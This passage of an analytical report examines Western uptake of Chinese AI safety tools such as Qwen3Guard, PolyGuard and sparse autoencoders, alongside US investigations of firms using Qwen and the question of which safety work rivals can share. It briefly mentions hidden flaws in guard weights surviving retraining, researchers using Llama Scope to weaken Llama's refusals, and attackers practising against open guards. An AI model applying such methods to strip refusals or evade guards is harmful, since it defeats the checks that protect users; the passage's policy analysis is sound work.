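But the benefits are different, because a company that avoids Chinese general models gives something up. When the chairmen wrote to DoorDash in July 2026, they acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In the ranking the committees later cited, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

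A company that avoids Chinese guards gives up very little, at least in English, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard is free, has the same licence as Qwen3Guard and is about as accurate. Even slight distrust of Alibaba, or a wish to avoid explaining the choice to customers, is enough to make a company choose OpenAI's model. Chinese origin could keep many companies away from Qwen3Guard, even though it would take much stronger distrust to keep them away from Qwen itself.

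If this is right, Qwen3Guard should do best where the Western alternatives are weak. One case fits. *SalamahBench*, a paper by a partly Western team, uses Qwen3Guard to judge Arabic responses, a choice made after it agreed with human labels far more often than Llama Guard 4 did. But one case can't separate the effect of origin from that of quality.

Companies that use Chinese models also have a new reason to keep quiet about it. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The House chairmen who opened an investigation of Airbnb the following April cited that remark as their main concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). A company that runs Qwen3Guard gains little by announcing it and now risks a similar inquiry. The lack of known Western deployments is therefore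 even weaker evidence that Western companies avoid these models than it was before the investigation.

The US government has also accused Alibaba of copying American models. In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said Alibaba had improved Qwen by training it on large amounts of these models' output. The accusation could make a company's lawyers or public relations staff wary of the Qwen name, even though it has nothing to do with hidden flaws.

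### Western guards built with Chinese models

PolyGuard helps to separate the origin of a guard's developers from the origin of its base model. Most of its developers are based in the United States, but they trained one version from a Chinese model, Qwen. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages, which combine real conversations with translations of the data behind WildGuard, an American guard. The developers also chose the 14 categories of harm, which include elections and defamation but nothing as broad as "politically sensitive topics".

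Users who object to Alibaba's control over the labels might accept PolyGuard, since Alibaba had no part in its labels. But those who fear something hidden in Qwen's weights would have to reject PolyGuard too, because retraining may not remove such a flaw.

The Chinese base may also affect how PolyGuard treats political text. On the prompts in PolST, Qwen's private political test set, PolyGuard scored 48.3, while none of the American guards scored above 20. PolyGuard could have inherited some political sensitivity from Qwen, but its makers also trained it on Chinese text, which could explain the difference. Training a non-Chinese base model on the same data and running it on similar prompts would help settle this.

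PolyGuard has Western developers, but its Qwen version had only 757 downloads in a month, according to a page archived in July 2026. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Gen had 11,613, possibly in a different month. PolyGuard is about as good as Qwen3Guard at labelling English prompts, so the gap suggests that a well-known developer, wider language coverage and support in popular software can matter more than having a Western developer.

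Two other Western developers, Switzerland's Apertus project and Nvidia, used Qwen models to label training data for safety. Their final products don't contain Qwen, so an AI bill of materials might not list it unless the rules covered models used to make training data. A strict ban on Chinese models could therefore exclude PolyGuard but not Nvidia's guard, although Qwen contributed to both.

### Which safety work rivals can share

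*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related question for governments and researchers. It argues that whether rival states can cooperate on AI safety without undue risk depends on the type of work. It considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other, and finds that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, may be suitable.

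Downloading a published file involves much less cooperation than a joint project. A Western user of Qwen3Guard or Llama Scope reveals nothing to the maker beyond the download request, so the risk of exposing sensitive information is a small concern. The other two risks vary by tool.

Guard models give the other side the most opportunity for harm, because users rely on verdicts they can't fully check. They add little to a rival's dangerous capabilities. However, an attacker can practise against any open guard in private, and a government could use a good one for censorship.

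SAEs, by contrast, offer little opportunity for sabotage, but they can help people change what a model does. Alibaba promotes Qwen-Scope partly as a way to improve its models, and the researchers in Sydney used Llama Scope to weaken Llama's refusals. Alibaba's warning on Qwen-Scope's download pages suggests that the company sees this risk too.

Test sets are probably the safest thing to share, and the closest to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour. People can read every prompt and change any label they dispute. If Alibaba published PolST, Western users could see what its guard treats as political harm without trusting the guard.

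Western uptake doesn't follow this order of risk. Qwen3Guard, by this reasoning the riskiest of these tools to rely on, has several Western hosts and a growing number of outside tests, while only two Western papers are confirmed to rely on Llama Scope. Far more companies need a filter than an SAE, and that seems to have affected uptake more than the risks scholars worry about.
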